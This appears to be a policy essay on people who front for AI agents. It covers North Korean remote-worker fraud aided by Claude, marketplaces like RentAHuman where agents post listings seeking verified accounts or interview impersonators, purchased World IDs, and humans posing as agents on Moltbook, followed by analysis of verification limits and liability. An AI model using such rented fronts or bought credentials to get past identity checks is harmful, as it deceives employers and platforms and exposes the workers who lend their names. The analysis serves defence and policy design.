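A person can run an errand for an AI agent without being a front for it. A man who photographs a shop window for an agent deceives nobody. If he phones the shop and asks the agent's questions as if he were a customer, he is acting as a front, because the staff think they are dealing with him and not with the agent.

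### Remote jobs under other people's names

The best-documented cases of people acting as fronts involve helping other people, not AI agents. In July 2025 a federal judge sentenced Christina Chapman, of Litchfield Park, Arizona, to 102 months in prison for helping North Korean IT workers pose as Americans and get remote jobs. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American businesses and two foreign ones, and brought in more than $17 million for Chapman and the North Korean government. She kept the employers' laptops at her home so that the work seemed to come from the United States. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops when they searched the house in October 2023.

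The IRS calls the identities "stolen or borrowed" at one point, so some of their owners may have agreed to lend them. Much of the income was reported to the tax and social security authorities under those people's names. Fortune (2025) reported that Chapman had to pay a judgment of $176,850, the same amount she had charged the North Koreans. The total is about 1 percent of the scheme's revenue, or about $2,600 per identity.

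These were people hiding behind other people, but AI was already doing part of their work. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, found that North Korean operatives had used Claude to invent backgrounds, get jobs at large American technology companies and keep them. Some could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. If an agent took over the rest of the job, the employer would see the same name, American address and finished code. The operator would no longer need one skilled worker for every job or two, so the main limit on the fraud would become the supply of people willing to lend their identities.

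An AI disclosure rule would do little about this, because the workers were already lying about who they were. The EU's rule also generally exempts people who pass on an AI's output themselves.

Prosecutors have since brought more cases. In April 2026 the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* announced prison terms of 108 months for Kejia Wang and 92 months for Zhenxing Wang. Their scheme used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies, and earned North Korea more than $5 million. Six American facilitators, including the two men, received a total of nearly $700,000. That was about 14 percent of the revenue, a far larger share than Chapman's, though they also set up shell companies and handled millions of dollars in payments. Eight other defendants were still at large.

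In September 2026, federal agents targeted more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices, according to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026). The next month, the Justice Department announced the arrest of two Americans whom it accuses of helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) treats the Texas homes as the source of that money, but the department did not answer when Greig's publication asked whether the arrests and searches were connected. Much of the indictment concerns a third American, who ran a shell company, but prosecutors did not charge him or explain why not.

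### Accounts and credentials for sale

Accounts that have already passed a phone or identity check have been on sale for years. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) cites earlier research on merchants who sold phone-verified accounts. These merchants had registered 10 to 20 percent of all Twitter accounts later flagged as spam, and earned between $127,000 and $459,000 in ten months.

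Similar requests now appear on an ordinary public website. Mehta and Deshkumar examined 303 listings on RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 where AI agents can hire people. Eight listings asked for accounts. Some offered $12 to $15 each to as many as 100 workers, and one offered $150 for a verified account with a financial company. Four other listings sought people to pose as someone else professionally. The most explicit offered $60 an hour to a native English speaker to take over another person's job interviews and daily meetings. The listings don't show whether anyone accepted these offers.

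People have sold World IDs too. In 2023, traders offered them to buyers in China, and World acknowledged several hundred cases in which people were paid to enrol and the credential went to someone else's phone. World later added a face check, in which the phone compares a selfie with the Orb's picture from enrolment. On websites that request this check, a buyer can pass only if the seller agrees to take the selfie, but other websites get no protection from it.

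### Agents that hire people

RentAHuman lets software search for workers, post tasks and release payment. Its homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles in December 2026. These profiles belong to people who have offered to work, and there is little evidence that AI agents employ many of them.

In February, software had posted 99 of the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected. Some accounts posted new tasks less than a minute apart, but they could not rule out that a person was directing the software. In May, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 genuine task listings, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Only 72 carried a label naming an agent or bot as the client, and those came from 20 display names. More than half of the 779 had been cancelled, and two rival marketplaces were nearly empty.

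The counts of 99 and 72 measure different things, so the fall is not evidence that agents lost interest. In February, 300 of the 303 listings labeled the client "human", including every listing that software had posted. Workers therefore had no reliable way to know whether a machine was hiring them.

The company's founders describe practical uses in *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backs the company, including recordings of household chores for training robots, photographs taken inside shops, and a laundromat managed by an AI. One automated system in the February data posted seven tasks asking workers to phone a public library and send the answers directly to its software.

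Many of the best-known jobs were closer to publicity. Wilkins (2026) describes in Futurism how an agent called Lobsty Klawfman hired a man in Mexico to release a lobster into the sea, then scolded him for sending photographs instead of video. The agent could not see pictures, so its anonymous human handlers had told it what he had sent. The man complained that he had not received his $270, while the handlers said they had paid. A reporter for *Wired* offered himself for hire at $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

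Workers also disclose far more than their clients do. YeckehZaare found that 30.9 percent of the task listings required proof that identified the worker, and 24.4 percent required signing in to, verifying or posting from an outside account. A worker might send a copy of her driving licence to a client who has given her no name and may be software. She has good reason to want principal disclosure, since the task could be part of a fraud and the police would find her before they found the client.

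JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) argues that no contract or labour law was written for AI agents that hire people, because no legal system recognises the agent as a person. This seems too pessimistic about contracts. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets a program form a contract with an individual and binds whoever uses the program. The worker's difficulty is finding out who that is. Labour law is more of a problem, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists liability for an agent's unlawful instructions as an open question.

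### People posing as agents

On Moltbook, people instead posed as AI agents. The site opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum where only agents could post and people could only read. Within days, agents appeared to be founding a religion, debating their own consciousness and declaring humanity obsolete. People posing as agents wrote some of the most widely shared posts, according to an *MIT Technology Review* report summarised in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Moltbook’s Episode Turns Out To Be Theatrics*.

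In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure how much of the activity on Moltbook was human. Agents on the site normally woke at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, so Li measured how evenly each account spaced its posts by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by their average. An account that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of an autonomous agent, and 54.8 percent scored above 1, which suggested that a person repeatedly intervened. None of six viral episodes started with a clearly autonomous account.

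Uneven timing is weak evidence about any one account, because a developer can schedule posts at random. Li's main evidence comes from a security breach that closed the site for 44 hours and forced every agent to log in again. In the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted were irregular ones. This suggests that their owners were paying attention, but every agent needed a person to reconnect it, so it is weaker evidence of who had written the posts. The finding about ownership is firmer. The security firm Wiz, which Li cites, found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed.

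A person had reason to pretend to be a machine because a manifesto against humanity is news only if a machine wrote it. Disclosure laws don't address this. They are written for machines that pose as people, and nobody checks whether an account labelled as an AI is really run by one. Someone who wants to threaten a neighbour or promote a cryptocurrency could call their account an autonomous agent and blame the software.

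### When a front is worth the money

For an operator, renting a front pays when

G > P + (q × F)

where G is the gain from one identity, P is its price, q is the chance of getting caught and F is the loss if that happens. The last two multiplied together are the expected penalty.

In Chapman's case, the first two terms were roughly $250,000 in revenue per identity and about $2,600 for her fee. The fee leaves out the cost of obtaining the identities and paying the workers, but the scheme would probably still have been profitable if she had charged ten times as much. An account that earns $5 from spam before a platform removes it cannot cover the cost of even a $12 front. A measure that adds $20 to the price of an identity may therefore stop spam on a forum and have no effect on job fraud.

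**Limiting each person to one account** raises the price of each verified account. Suppose a forum account earns its operator $20, and a front charges $50 for an afternoon of verifying accounts. The operator makes money if she can verify ten accounts, which cost him $5 each, but loses money if she can verify only one. But the limit applies to each site separately. The North Koreans used 68 identities at 309 American companies, an average of more than four companies per identity, and a limit of one job per applicant at each company would not have exposed them. A limit across all employers would need a shared record of who works where, which would also expose people who lawfully hold two jobs.

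Such limits do not burden most people, but they are a serious problem for a woman who writes about local politics under one pseudonym and seeks advice about a violent husband under another on the same platform. She has to give up one of the accounts or let readers connect them.

**Expiry** reduces what an operator gains from borrowing an identity. Suppose he pays someone $50 once for the use of her credential, and the account it supports earns $20 a month. The account would earn $240 over a year, but if the credential expires after two months, it earns only $40 and he loses money. He can pay her to renew it, so expiry works best when renewal is a nuisance. That also burdens honest holders, especially those who live far from an issuer or are in hiding.

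**Fresh checks** of the original holder's face stop a buyer with a stolen or purchased account. Someone who willingly lends their identity has to stay available for these checks instead of selling access once, and will want more money for it. Reddit's passkey checks would do much less because any human can pass them.

Repeated face checks probably burden honest anonymous users the most. At each check, they have to trust again that nobody keeps the picture or links it to what they have just posted. Errors also add up. If a monthly check wrongly rejects 1 percent of genuine holders each time, about 11 percent will fail at least once in a year, assuming the errors are independent. The share would be higher for people whose faces the software recognizes less accurately.

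**Liability** does little to raise the expected penalty for an operator in a country that will not arrest him, but it can still raise the price he pays for a front. A front who thinks she has a 5 percent chance of losing $100,000 should ask for at least $5,000. This works only if she knows about the risk. Someone who thinks she is renting out a spare account for harmless advertising will not charge for that risk, and the owner of a stolen identity never sets a price. Honest users lose little as long as the rule covers only people who knowingly help with a deception.

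### Whom to hold liable

American law already covers fronts who join a fraud. Chapman and the Wangs went to prison for ordinary crimes such as wire fraud conspiracy and money laundering, and their prosecutors needed no rule about AI or disclosure. A sentence of eight or nine years makes sense for someone who ran such an operation for years, but it would be far too harsh for a student who sold one account for $12. Temporarily losing the right to verify another account might be enough to deter him.

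The operator gains most and is the fairest person to hold responsible. California's SB 1001 can already apply when a bot runs a rented account, because it defines a bot by who produces the posts, not by whose name is on the account. But it doesn't apply to the operator if the person renting out the account pastes in each post herself. The state's new ban on using AI to invent participation in public business also doesn't seem to cover cases where that person agrees to take part. Enforcing either law also requires finding an operator who has paid someone else to be visible.

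A marketplace is easier to find. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules and applied them to their 303 listings. The rules flagged 52 listings, and they judged only one of those harmless. This result overstates how well screening would work, because they wrote the rules after classifying the same listings, and a poster could get past most of the rules by rewording a request. Their figures are also hard to reconcile, since the six categories of abuse contain 35 listings but the test counts 51. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a harder problem, that each step of a harmful job can look innocent. One worker might open an account and another answer its messages without either seeing the whole job.

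Screening out obvious requests for accounts and impersonators is inexpensive, so a marketplace has little excuse for not doing it. A marketplace could also verify whoever funds each task and keep the name in case a court needs it. This form of identity escrow would burden clients but not workers. Making general platforms liable for every person who fronts for a machine is riskier. A forum cannot tell that a member has lent her account to a machine, so it would protect itself by checking everyone's face or identity documents, as EFF feared when California proposed duties for platforms in 2018.

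All three kinds of liability depend on how the law defines a front. A ban on presenting a machine's words as a person's own would cover a mayor who reads out a speech an aide drafted with a chatbot, a manager whose assistant answers her email with AI, and the man who speaks through an AI copy of his voice. It would also cover a pseudonymous writer who uses software to disguise her style, and she could defend herself only by explaining who she is and how she works.

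A narrower offence would cover only people who knowingly let another party use their identity to pass a check meant for them personally, in order to help deceive somebody for gain. That would include a person who sits an interview for an agent's operator. It would leave out the mayor and the writer who put their names to text a machine helped write, because nobody promised their audiences unaided prose. A daughter who logs in to a clinic's website for her elderly father passes a check meant for him, but she isn't deceiving the clinic for gain.

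The words "for gain" would still cover some people whom many would want to protect. During the Hollywood blacklist, the screenwriter Dalton Trumbo, whom the studios would not hire because of his politics, sold *Roman Holiday* under the name of his friend Ian McLellan Hunter. Hunter was a front, and the studio paid for a script it would have refused from its real author. A legislature could limit the offence to fronts for automated activity, which would spare a writer in Trumbo's position unless he had written the script with an AI.
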